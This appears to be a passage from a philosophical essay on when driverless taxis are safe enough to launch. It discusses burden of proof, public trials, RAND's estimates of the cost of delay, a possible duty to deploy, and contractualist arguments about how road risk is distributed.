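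Much of this applies to the taxi. A cyclist has more to lose from a mistaken launch than the company has from a mistaken delay, which is a reason to require more than a preponderance of the evidence. Proving beyond a reasonable doubt that the taxi reduces deaths could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and a safe fleet would save nobody in the meantime. The point about correcting mistakes is weaker here, because the company can withdraw a dangerous fleet but can't bring back the people the fleet has killed. An intermediate standard therefore seems about right for a citywide launch, although the figure should still depend on the stakes and how easily the company can reverse its decision.

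It may seem that statistics alone should never be enough proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner did not take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one on that basis. In another case, a bus hits a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. That figure alone does not seem enough for her to win a lawsuit against the company, even though it is well above 50%.

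Some philosophers consider this reluctance a bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable too. Others try to justify it. One suggestion is that the evidence is incomplete, and the court should expect the plaintiff to produce more. Another is that the probability depends on which group the person is placed in, and that choice is arbitrary. For example, someone at a rodeo where most of the crowd sneaked in might also belong to a group of people who nearly always pay.

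The directors want to know how often a fleet will crash, not whether someone is to blame, so statistics are the right kind of evidence. They would be the wrong kind if, after a crash, the company used its fleet's excellent average to show that one taxi had driven carefully. Both suggestions also apply to the launch. A company that offers only a crash rate, with nothing about the car's design or known faults, has left out evidence that an authority should expect to see. Its rate may also be quite different depending on whether the company counts all its miles or only those driven on similar streets with the current software.

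### Who loses if the evidence is unclear

Someone must also bear the burden of proof, and that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. California puts this burden on the manufacturer, which must make the case for safety before it gets a permit. After launch, much of the burden passes to regulators, who must identify a defect before they can force a recall.

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, distinguishes two versions. The weaker version permits governments to restrict an activity before they have proof that it is dangerous. The stronger one requires the developer to prove that it is safe. The paper cites a judge who, dissenting in a 1995 case about nuclear tests, argued for shifting the burden of proof to the party creating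 a danger because that party often holds most of the information about it. This is true of the taxi company, which has the test logs.

The usual objection, that delay is dangerous too, is mainly an objection to demanding near certainty. Crashes killed more than 39,000 Americans in a recent year, and those deaths are as irreversible as any that a driverless taxi might cause. A rule based only on the risks of new technology could keep a safer option from replacing a very dangerous practice. But the authority can require the company to produce the evidence and still accept a moderate standard, such as 75% confidence, which would cause much less delay.

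*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends that developers of advanced AI models bear the burden of proof. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that these developers currently choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own precautions are sufficient. A burden of proof does little good if the company that bears it also decides whether the proof is sufficient, so the taxi company should have to convince someone who can refuse the permit.

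In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając (2024) makes a more precise proposal, in which the burden depends on whether a claim is about one weapon or all of them. Anyone who wants to use a particular weapon must prove, with realistic tests, that it can comply with the laws of war. He suspects that many designs will fail. But people who want to ban all such weapons often claim that none could ever comply, and he thinks a single counterexample refutes that claim. He gives the example of an uncrewed fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic.

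Advocates of a ban also object, for example, that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent or violate the dignity of the soldiers they kill. Zając puts the burden of proving these objections on the advocates, because governments have a duty to defend their citizens and a ban would make them give up a large military advantage. This part of his argument is less convincing, because he assumes the advantage for the sake of argument but requires his opponents to rely on values that everyone accepts. Someone who relies on a speculative benefit should have to prove the benefit too.

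The division is still useful for taxis. The company should have to prove that its car is safe enough for the streets where it will drive. Someone who would ban every driverless taxi, however safe, is making a much broader claim and should have to defend it. A company that claims its service will save lives should also have to support that claim, because the benefit determines how much risk is acceptable.

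### Testing on the public

If testing off the road can't establish whether the cars are safe enough, the company can launch a few and learn from them, as California's permits and the supervised stages of the tenfold rule both allow. This can provide a lot of evidence at little risk. Thirty taxis, each driving about as much as one of Waymo's, would cover a million miles in eight months. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes over that distance. If injuries follow the same pattern as deaths in the example, a safe fleet would have about 0.75 and a dangerous one about 7.5.

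Suppose the directors agree in advance to expand only if the trial produces no more than two injury crashes. A dangerous fleet would pass about 2% of the time, and a safe one would fail about 4% of the time. Directors who were 60% confident before the trial that the fleet was safe would be almost 99% confident after it passed. If the fleet was dangerous, the trial would have roughly a one in 80 chance of causing an extra death, while the full service would be expected to cause 12.

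Real trials are less decisive, because injuries are only an indirect guide to deaths, and testing thirty cars in daylight provides little evidence about driving at night or a fleet of three thousand. The company would need further trial stages to find out.

Both supporters and critics of driverless cars compare their deployment to a drug trial. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who thinks the results are already good enough that cities should expand the services quickly, just as researchers end a trial early when it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. It also quotes someone who wrote a book on driverless cars and believes regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. The number of deaths does not support either conclusion without a comparison group. Patients can die in a trial of a drug that saves lives, so researchers need to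 know how many would have died without it.

The comparison raises a more troubling problem for the company, because patients in a drug trial agree to take part, but the cyclist did not agree to share the road with an experimental taxi. Koopman and Widen describe early deployment as a possible transfer of risk, in which people on the road today face more danger so that people in the future will be safer. They accuse the industry of glossing over this when it talks of a moral imperative to reduce road deaths, and they note that the future benefit may never arrive. The company cannot answer simply that the trial will produce excellent evidence. As Douglas notes, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, whether or not the results are accurate.

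One reply is that learners are allowed to drive without cyclists' consent, so consent can't be necessary for every risk on the road. But most people were learners once, or benefit from a system that lets people learn to drive, whereas the taxi company is exposing strangers to a risk for profit. Another reply is that elected governments can consent on the public's behalf. This gives the trial some legitimacy, especially if local residents had a say, but a cyclist who opposed it still hasn't personally agreed to the risk.

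The best reply is that the trial may not increase the cyclist's risk. At 60% confidence, the taxis in the example have an expected death rate 8% lower than human drivers. If the taxis replace human driving and the improvement extends to cyclists, she is slightly safer on average, so nobody is sacrificing her safety for future road users. At 50% confidence, the expected rate is 10% higher than the human rate. The trial might still save many lives in the long run, but she would bear extra risk for other people's benefit.

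The company should therefore try to make the first stage no riskier than the driving it replaces, for example by keeping an employee at the wheel or avoiding difficult junctions. Before the trial begins, it should also publish its rule for stopping, which someone outside the company should enforce. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes something similar for AI services that people use for advice or companionship. Providers would need evidence in proportion to the role they offer, but wouldn't have to rule out every possible long-term harm before release. By that principle, the company needs less evidence to run thirty taxis in daylight than to run a citywide service, but it can't use the permit for the thirty taxis as proof that it is ready to serve the whole city.

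## Can deployment be morally required?

Some supporters of driverless cars think the directors are morally required to launch as soon as the taxi is safer than the drivers it replaces. Crashes kill more than 100 Americans a day, and a taxi that stays in the garage prevents none of those deaths. The people it would have saved are as real as anyone it might hit, even though nobody can name them in advance. If the company could save them with little sacrifice, keeping the taxi off the road looks like letting them die.

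### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, estimated how many people would die because of a delay in introducing driverless cars. It compared letting consumers buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The model is not a forecast, because its users supply their own assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 scenarios. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives than early release, and in some scenarios it led to more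 than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, Americans start buying cars that are 10% safer in 2020. The cars are 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the country's driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

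A rough calculation shows that the early launch's advantage depends on how much the cars improve afterward. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 Americans every year, and the driverless cars' safety and share of traffic both rise at a constant rate. The early launch then saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and the late one 432,000, which is almost the same ratio as RAND's. But if the early cars never became more than 10% safer, they would save only 96,000 lives, far fewer than the late launch. For the early launch to save more lives, the cars have to be at least 46% safer by 2035.

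RAND expected self-driving cars to improve mainly by driving on public roads, so a wide release would speed up their improvement. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment, but they thought such improvement was implausible. It looks much more plausible now, because Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with a fleet of about 4,000 taxis, which does less than 0.01% of US driving.

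Waiting can still lead to more deaths, because people replace their cars slowly and a late launch delays that replacement. Suppose the cars went on sale only in 2035, having become 90% safer by then without being on sale. If they again took 40 years to reach 80% of the traffic, they would save about 441,000 lives by 2070, roughly half as many as the early launch. They would save as many as the early launch only if people adopted them within about ten years.

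Releasing cars at the 10% mark also poses a practical problem. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a sceptical blog post, doubted that anyone credible could say when the cars had become safer than human drivers. By RAND's earlier calculations, proving such a small reduction in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving. Regulators aiming for that mark could easily release cars more dangerous than human drivers.

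An early disaster might also halt the programme. In a news story that Consumer Watchdog reprinted, Groves warned that deaths could put the technology "on ice for 20 years". In the rough calculation, if that happened in 2025 and nearly perfect cars returned in 2045, they would save about 300,000 lives by 2070, fewer than if regulators had waited until 2040. Even so, launching early would save more lives on average unless the chance of such a halt was above about 76%. A five-year delay is easier to justify. It would save about 144,000 fewer lives, but would be worthwhile if it removed a 27% chance of a 20-year halt. Kalra thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

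### Should the trial end early?

RAND's argument was about cars slightly better than human drivers, but a newer argument starts from Waymo's much better record. In the *New York Times* in December 2025, Jonathan Slotkin, the neurosurgeon Schneier quoted, compared that record to a drug trial so successful that doctors would end it early. He said in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* that driverless cars could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

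In Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, published in May 2026, Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians, including a former US surgeon general, write that the safety data have "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore". Their requests are milder than the comparison with a trial might suggest. They want federal rules that require every operator to report its mileage and submit to independent audits, and they want states to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules based on evidence. They also support safer roads and public transport, and they aren't asking anyone to give up driving.

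One signatory, Daniel Kraft, went further in an interview with Hospitalogy (2026), calling for Congress to create a transport board similar to the independent boards that monitor drug trial results and can recommend stopping a trial. The transport board would have the power to stop unsafe driverless trials and also to end the "human-driver placebo arm" once the benefit is overwhelming. Hospitalogy concludes that the burden of proof now falls on people who want to prevent deployment.

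The comparison with clinical trials is weaker than it looks, because most such trials assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups are alike in other ways. Waymo instead chose the cities and streets where its cars drove, and researchers built a human comparison group from crash records. The difference in injury crashes is so large that a poor match between the groups probably can't explain all of it, but the result applies only to similar driving.

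A monitoring board would also have decided in advance which outcome mattered and how large a benefit would justify stopping a trial, whereas Slotkin made his judgement after seeing the results. Hospitalogy compares these results to a "mortality reduction", but Waymo's figures are for serious injuries, and the evidence about deaths is still inconclusive. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) calls Slotkin's position compelling but says far more driving is needed before anyone trusts the trend.

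Waymo employees wrote the main study that the letter cites, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*. Slotkin told Axios that nobody is paying him or Topol for their advocacy and that neither has a financial interest in a driverless-car company. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators can demand the underlying records. The signatories want a similar check, with auditors comparing crash data against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. The independent IIHS count already supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less, though by a smaller margin.

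When a drug trial ends early, patients can still refuse the drug, and its side effects fall mostly on those who take it. Robotaxis can also hurt people who never ride in them. As with the small trial, that objection is much weaker if the taxis make those people safer on average.

Slotkin's argument is therefore strongest against a ban in a city similar to those where Waymo already operates. It gives little support to rapid national expansion, and none to deployment by a company without a comparable record.

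### More driving, and other ways to save lives

Safer cars can still lead to more deaths if people drive more. Zipper expects robotaxis to increase driving because they are more pleasant than other taxis, and he imagines owners of driverless cars commuting for hours or sending them out empty to earn fares. If driverless cars reduce crashes per mile by a fraction s, the total number of crashes falls only if driving grows by less than s/(1 − s). The table assumes that driverless cars do all the driving.

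| Fewer crashes per mile | Extra driving that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 82% | 456% |

Extra travel is a serious objection to releasing cars at RAND's 10% mark, although RAND's model lets users account for it. The objection is much weaker against Waymo, whose 82% reduction in injury crashes is in the last row. About half of Waymo's California mileage is empty, so a taxi that replaces a private car drives roughly two miles for every mile it carries someone. It would need half the private car's crash rate per mile to avoid increasing the number of crashes. By its own figures, Waymo still has about 64% fewer injury crashes for each mile with a passenger. Replacing a bus or train could add risk even if nobody travelled further, because public transport is already so safe.

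Critics also object that there are better ways to save lives. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) accuses promoters of presenting driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths and steering discussion away from the alternatives. Zipper lists several alternatives that he thinks are cheaper and quicker, including speed cameras, roundabouts, protected bike lanes and technology that keeps drivers within the speed limit. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic.

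A city can build roundabouts and also give Waymo a permit. RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes a possible America in 2050 where highly automated cars are widely used, roads are designed to slow traffic, and better trauma care saves more of the injured. Zipper agrees that governments can pursue several measures at once, but he worries that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to postpone unpopular measures. Voters could reasonably hold politicians to their other plans for that reason, but it is a poor reason to refuse a permit that costs the city little. His objection is much stronger against subsidies, because money spent on robotaxis can't also pay for bike lanes.

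Other safety measures also reduce how much good driverless cars can do. If those measures halved road deaths, the early launch in the rough calculation would save 420,000 lives instead of 840,000. The case for a duty to deploy is therefore weaker in Oslo, where the roads are already safer, than in Phoenix.

### Would people have to stop driving?

If driverless cars become safe enough, the duty might extend to everyone who drives. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, Sparrow and Howard think human driving should be illegal, and they call anyone who insists on driving when a safer machine is available "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They reason that people have much less right to risk the lives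 of strangers who haven't agreed than to risk their own. They cite the strong support for drink-driving laws as evidence that the public resents unnecessary risks.

The same argument seems to support making speed limiters compulsory, since they would also save many lives, yet there is little public demand for this. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a limiter as a restriction, whereas a driverless car frees them from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse a driverless car. They may be right about how the public will react, but that doesn't show that refusing a limiter is morally any better. If their principle is right, many people may already be driving in ways they can't justify.

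Bhargava and Berkey develop the argument more carefully in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. When two ways of doing something are equally available and comparably effective, but one puts other people at significantly higher risk, they think a person must choose the safer way, even if it costs modestly more. They count even a 5% or 10% higher risk as significant. This principle explains why it is wrong to drive drunk when a sober friend could drive. It would also make ordinary driving wrong once driverless cars were as easy to get as other cars, cost about the same, worked as well and put other people at less risk. Enjoying driving would be no excuse, but enthusiasts could still drive on private tracks.

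A common objection to duties to save lives is that the duty to prevent harm is usually weaker than the duty not to cause it. Bhargava and Berkey's argument largely avoids this objection, because drivers who refuse to switch are creating an avoidable danger themselves, not just failing to rescue someone from a danger that other people created.

Their conditions are still far from met, however. They mean cars that can drive anywhere without human attention. Waymo serves only some cities, and Zipper reports that in San Francisco it charges more than ride-hailing services with human drivers. Someone who already owns a car would usually pay much more to travel by robotaxi. At most, people in those cities may have a duty to choose a Waymo over a human-driven taxi when the price and the wait are about the same.

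The safer choice also depends on who would otherwise be driving. In the earlier example, careful drivers crashed 31% less often than average. A robotaxi 20% safer than average would be about 16% more dangerous than one of them, so a careful driver who switched would put other people at greater risk. Sparrow and Howard raise the related problem that careful drivers who switched would also be putting themselves in more danger for other people's benefit. They expect the cars to surpass even the best drivers soon after surpassing the average one. Until then, any duty to switch should fall first on the most dangerous drivers. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* makes a similar case about people whose medical conditions greatly increase their risk on the road. Drunk people already have a duty not to drive, and they would have less excuse for driving if a robotaxi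 were available.

Bhargava and Berkey think governments should eventually be allowed to ban the sale of new conventional cars for use on public roads. They compare this to compulsory vaccination, which also protects other people, and does so more as more people take part. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. If these estimates are right, most of the benefit will come late, since the average number of lives saved per percentage point rises from about 110 at 10% to 241 at 90%. Slotkin told NPR that the benefits might instead be disproportionately large early on, and suggested, with numbers he made up to illustrate the point, that 30% adoption could reduce deaths by 40%.

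The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that armies might have a moral duty to use autonomous weapons if robots could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, because fewer civilians would die. He reasoned that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and that it won't shoot out of fear or revenge. Like Sparrow and Howard, he compares machines with people as they actually behave, not with a perfect standard. But autonomous weapons have no public record like the one for Waymo's taxis, and armies might use a cheaper weapon more often, which could cancel out any reduction in civilian deaths per attack.

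### What companies and governments owe

The duty to launch is much weaker for the taxi company. If it never launches, human drivers will cause the deaths that its taxis would have prevented. The company must not endanger people to save money, but it doesn't follow that it must spend the same amount to protect them from someone else.

In the earlier example, the citywide fleet would prevent 9.6 deaths if it was as safe as the engineers hoped. If the service lost $200 million, the company would be spending about $21 million for each death prevented. It is hard to see why its owners would be morally required to do that, especially if the same money could save more people in other ways. If the service was profitable, refusing to launch would be much harder to defend, but the company would probably want to launch anyway. A duty would matter more for a carmaker that shelved a safe driverless system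 to protect sales of its ordinary cars. It would be worse if the carmaker also used its patents to stop others from building one.

A person who holds back a lifeguard behaves worse than a bystander who doesn't swim out. A government that bans a safe driverless taxi service is similarly preventing someone else from saving lives. Governments also have a special responsibility for public safety. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) call protecting citizens from death and injury a central task of the state. They believe that even a small reduction in crashes would give the state a powerful moral reason to promote driverless cars, for example by ensuring that the cost of lawsuits doesn't stop companies from developing them.

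Still, holding back a would-be rescuer is reasonable if there is real doubt about whether they can swim. A regulator who asks for evidence and examines it promptly is not obstructing a rescue. The accusation is fairer against a government that would refuse permission however good the evidence was. The doctors' letter names New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that have effectively blocked driverless cars or are trying to.

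Some of the opposition is about jobs, since millions of Americans drive for a living. The signatories call foreseeable job losses that nobody plans for "its own kind of preventable harm", and Hospitalogy adds that losing a job can increase a person's risk of dying. These are good reasons to introduce the cars gradually and to support drivers who lose their work. They are weaker reasons for a permanent ban, because a state can compensate people for lost wages but can't bring back those who die in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

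Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that the state's duty applies only if the cars do not increase the risk of injury for any identifiable group. They think such an increase could be a major ethical problem even if total deaths fell.

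## Can fewer deaths overall justify deaths among people who would have been safe?

Suppose driverless taxis kill 20 people a year in a region where human drivers would have killed 100. The net saving is 80 lives a year. But who dies on the roads is largely a matter of chance, so hardly any of the 20 would have been among the 100. The taxis have therefore saved nearly 100 people and killed nearly 20 others who would have lived, and the survival of strangers does not compensate the people killed.

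The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this objection in a passage that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote. He imagined driverless cars halving US road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, perhaps by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have been safe. His figures imply that 12,000 people would die either way, which seems too high because small changes in timing can change who is hit. If a car arrives two seconds later, a different person may be on the crossing, so close to all 16,000 victims could be people who would otherwise have been safe.

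The objection rests on the idea that benefits to some people do not cancel harms to others. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody feels twice the pain. Likewise, when 100 people die, nobody suffers more than one death, so a company that kills someone needs a justification it could give to that person.

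As it stands, the objection would rule out far too much. A new roundabout also changes who is where and when, so some of the people who die after a city builds it would have lived if the city had left the junction alone. Few people think this is a reason not to build roundabouts. The objection counts against the taxis only if launching them is unfair to the people who die.

### Four ways to spread a risk

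Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, asks how anyone could justify exposing people to a risk of harms that would be wrong to inflict on them directly. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, take two policies from him, E and F, and add two of their own, G and H. In all four cases, 20 million people each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
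|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to nine fewer deaths than E, but Lenman objects to it because it would make the unlucky million's risk five times what it was, so about ten of them would die instead of two. His principle is that people who impose a risk must take all reasonable precautions, and must aim those precautions at the safety of each person affected. F violates this principle because it could not be justified to a member of the unlucky million as a precaution taken for her safety.

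Policy G is also unequal, but everyone's risk falls. Ten million people are as safe as they would be under E, and the other ten million are safer. Simpson and Müller would choose H over G if both were available, because H spreads the same number of deaths evenly. If H isn't available, they see no good reason to refuse G. They point out that a rule against making some people safer unless everyone else becomes equally safe would have forbidden rescues like Oskar Schindler's.

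Simpson and Müller use these policies to defend some autonomous weapons. When a country sends robots into battle instead of soldiers, its own soldiers face no risk, while civilians on the other side may still die. Those civilians were already in danger from human soldiers, so if the robots kill fewer of them, the change is like G, even though it can look as if the country has moved the risk from its soldiers to foreign civilians, as in F. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers now face the new risk that the dam will collapse, but they are better off if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

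Simpson and Müller derive two conditions from this. First, the system must pose less risk to the people exposed to it than the humans it replaces do. Otherwise, its use resembles F. Second, the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible, because anyone who leaves an avoidable danger in place has failed to take reasonable precautions.

Taken literally, the second condition is too strict for taxis, because they would hardly ever kill anyone if they drove at walking pace. Simpson and Müller also write of reducing the risk as far as reasonably possible, which is more sensible and close to the ALARP standard.

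The first condition is about each person's risk, so a lower crash rate per mile is not enough if driving increases so much that the risk still rises. A company could meet the condition in most of a city but fail it on a quiet street that fills with empty taxis, until it rerouted them.

### Before the crash and after it

Suppose a million people live in the region where taxis reduce deaths from 100 to 20 a year, and the risk is evenly spread. Each person's chance of dying on the roads in a given year falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. This includes the 20 people who will die, so keeping the taxis away would not have improved their chances, as they stood on the day of the launch.

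This is an ex ante justification, which depends on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin use it to reply to Lin. They imagine someone who has to travel from Egypt to South Africa and flies because it is safer than going by boat. If the plane crashes, flying was still the sensible choice. Similarly, even if a modern glued-in windscreen delays rescuers while an injured driver bleeds to death, it was still in her interest to have one.

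The philosopher Johann Frick developed this kind of justification within contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh one large one. Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify.

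Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third, even though the second and third both leave about 1,000 children dead. He asks what would be best for one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 and the second gives her 9.99 on average. The same holds for every other child, so doctors who choose the second can tell each family that they did what was best for their child. They could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine was certain to fail.

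An ex post view is based instead on the complaints of the people who will eventually suffer. If a million children receive the second vaccine, at least one is almost certain to die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. On this view, doctors should therefore choose the first vaccine. T. M. Scanlon, who developed contractualism, originally took this view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

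*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) defends the ex post view. Endörfer considers ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be hit. He argues that an ex post theorist can still allow the flights if the victims receive enough compensation, even though losing an arm is much worse than missing a flight. No payment can make up for a death, but he thinks the number of deaths can be used as a tiebreaker when people will die whatever we do. For example, if letting ambulances ignore traffic rules kills one person and making them obey kills two, we should let them ignore the rules. Some contractualists reject this use of numbers.

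If the tie-breaker is sound, the ex post view also supports launching the taxis, since 20 people will die with them and 100 without them. But it supports the launch only because the taxis prevent deaths. If they mostly provided trips that nobody would otherwise have made, the deaths they caused would have to be weighed against convenience, and an ex post theorist would oppose the launch.

The ex post view has more trouble with policy F, which leads to 11 deaths while E leads to 20. All the victims have the same complaint, so the tie-breaker favours F, and an ex post theorist who rejects F needs a separate objection based on its unfairness. On the ex ante view, the problem with F is that choosing it over E adds nine in a million to each unlucky person's risk, while choosing E over F adds less than one in a million to anyone else's. The ex ante view is therefore the better guide to whether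 a company may launch, although it gives too much weight to what the company happens to know.

### People who never ride

Passengers get a trip in return for the risk, but people who always walk do not. Simpson and Müller imagine a world, like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars. Rats, Badgers and Moles face a new danger that they never agreed to and don't benefit from. Driverless taxis are different if, as in the small trial, they replace cars that are more dangerous to pedestrians.

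In Koopman's example, pedestrian deaths tripled while total deaths fell, which would be a version of policy F. A company that relies on the ex ante justification therefore needs separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

Some ex ante theorists would allow a small increase in pedestrians' risk. Endörfer explains that they permit flights over people who never fly, because a very remote chance of injury is a smaller burden than giving up air travel. A company could use the same reasoning to justify making walking slightly more dangerous so that its passengers had cheaper trips. The first condition rules this out. This stricter rule seems right for taxis, since other drivers already make walking dangerous and a company can usually avoid adding to that danger.

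Even if everyone's risk falls, a company may divide the benefit unfairly. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, describes a car that has stopped across a country road in front of a driverless SUV. The SUV can swerve into a wall, with a 2% chance of killing its passenger. It can instead swerve across the other lane, which would barely endanger its passenger but would probably cause an oncoming truck to hit the stopped car. By Berkey's figures, there is a 63% chance that both people in the car would then die. Many buyers would prefer an SUV that always protects its own passengers. Berkey argues that companies should not sell such SUVs, partly because their first passengers are likely to be richer than the people the SUVs endanger.

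A company might reply that even an SUV like this would make everyone safer than they are now. Berkey would accept such a car if the only alternative were to leave the roads as they are, but he doubts that companies face that choice. Companies could tell customers that a car that treats everyone's safety equally is still much safer than driving themselves. A company that favours its passengers without needing to chooses policy G when H is available.

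Berkey thinks pedestrians and cyclists should bear an even smaller share of the risk, because they hardly endanger anyone. Kauppinen reaches a similar conclusion in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* In his example, a well-maintained driverless car goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or fall into a ravine with its user. Kauppinen thinks even a careful user bears a little responsibility for the danger, because the user, unlike the sunbather, chose a trip that might endanger someone. He would therefore program the car to favour the sunbather, perhaps giving the user a four in five chance of being the one at risk.

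This is harsh on someone who took a driverless taxi because it was safer for other people than driving. Berkey allows that such passengers could claim extra protection if everyone could afford to make the same choice.

### Groups that the system detects less well

Suppose the taxis halve the risk for most pedestrians but are slow to recognise wheelchair users, whose risk doubles. If wheelchair users previously accounted for one in 100 pedestrian deaths, total pedestrian deaths still fall by 48.5%. But wheelchair users are in the same position as the unlucky million in policy F. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reply to Lin does not apply to them, because their risk rises.

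The company may not know about the problem because it never tested the taxis with wheelchairs. On the evidence it has, the launch improves everyone's prospects, including those of wheelchair users. If an ex ante justification depends only on what the company knows, the company can make a launch easier to justify by not testing for such problems.

Rüger uses an example to show why this is troubling. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one in each, and 25 of the boxes are made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving each person inside with a relatively minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. When Rüger scores the outcomes out of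 10, each hostage's average prospect is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let Zeta die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that the strength of a complaint should depend on objective risk, not on what the decision-maker knows. That may give wheelchair users a complaint even if nobody has measured their risk. But a company also has to decide what to do before it knows everything. Frick thinks doctors may give a vaccine without first testing which children it will fail, if the test would be very expensive. They can tell each family that the vaccine would probably help their child, and that there are justifiable limits on what they can spend to find out more. A company couldn't say this to a wheelchair user, because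 it would cost very little to push a dummy in a wheelchair across a test track.

A company must therefore look for groups whose risk would rise before it can claim that a launch improves everyone's prospects. But it can't keep dividing people into smaller groups. With perfect foresight, every future victim would be a group of one whose risk had risen to 100%, and the ex ante view would become the ex post view. The groups that matter are those that somebody could identify in advance with reasonable effort, such as children or the residents of a particular street, but not the people who will happen to be crossing that street at a particular moment.

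If the company finds a group whose risk would rise, it can fix the fault or keep the taxis away from places where the fault would endanger that group. It might also pay for safer crossings, so that the group's total risk falls.

If none of this is possible, the first condition is hard to treat as absolute. Berkey would generally accept an unequal distribution of risk if that were the only way to reduce total harm, even if some people gained nothing. Frick gives more weight to the individual. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on safety measures expected to save two others later, but he accepts that the safety measures should take priority if they are expected to prevent enough deaths, perhaps about 20. By this reasoning, a slight and unavoidable increase in one group's risk could be acceptable if it saved thousands of lives. Multiplying a group's risk by five to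 save nine lives, as in F, would be much harder to justify.

### Does the company kill people or let them die?

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Many also think it can be wrong to harm one person even if that is the only way to prevent greater harm to others, a view that Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* takes seriously. The taxi company lets 100 people die if it stays out of the city, but it seems to kill 20 if it launches there.

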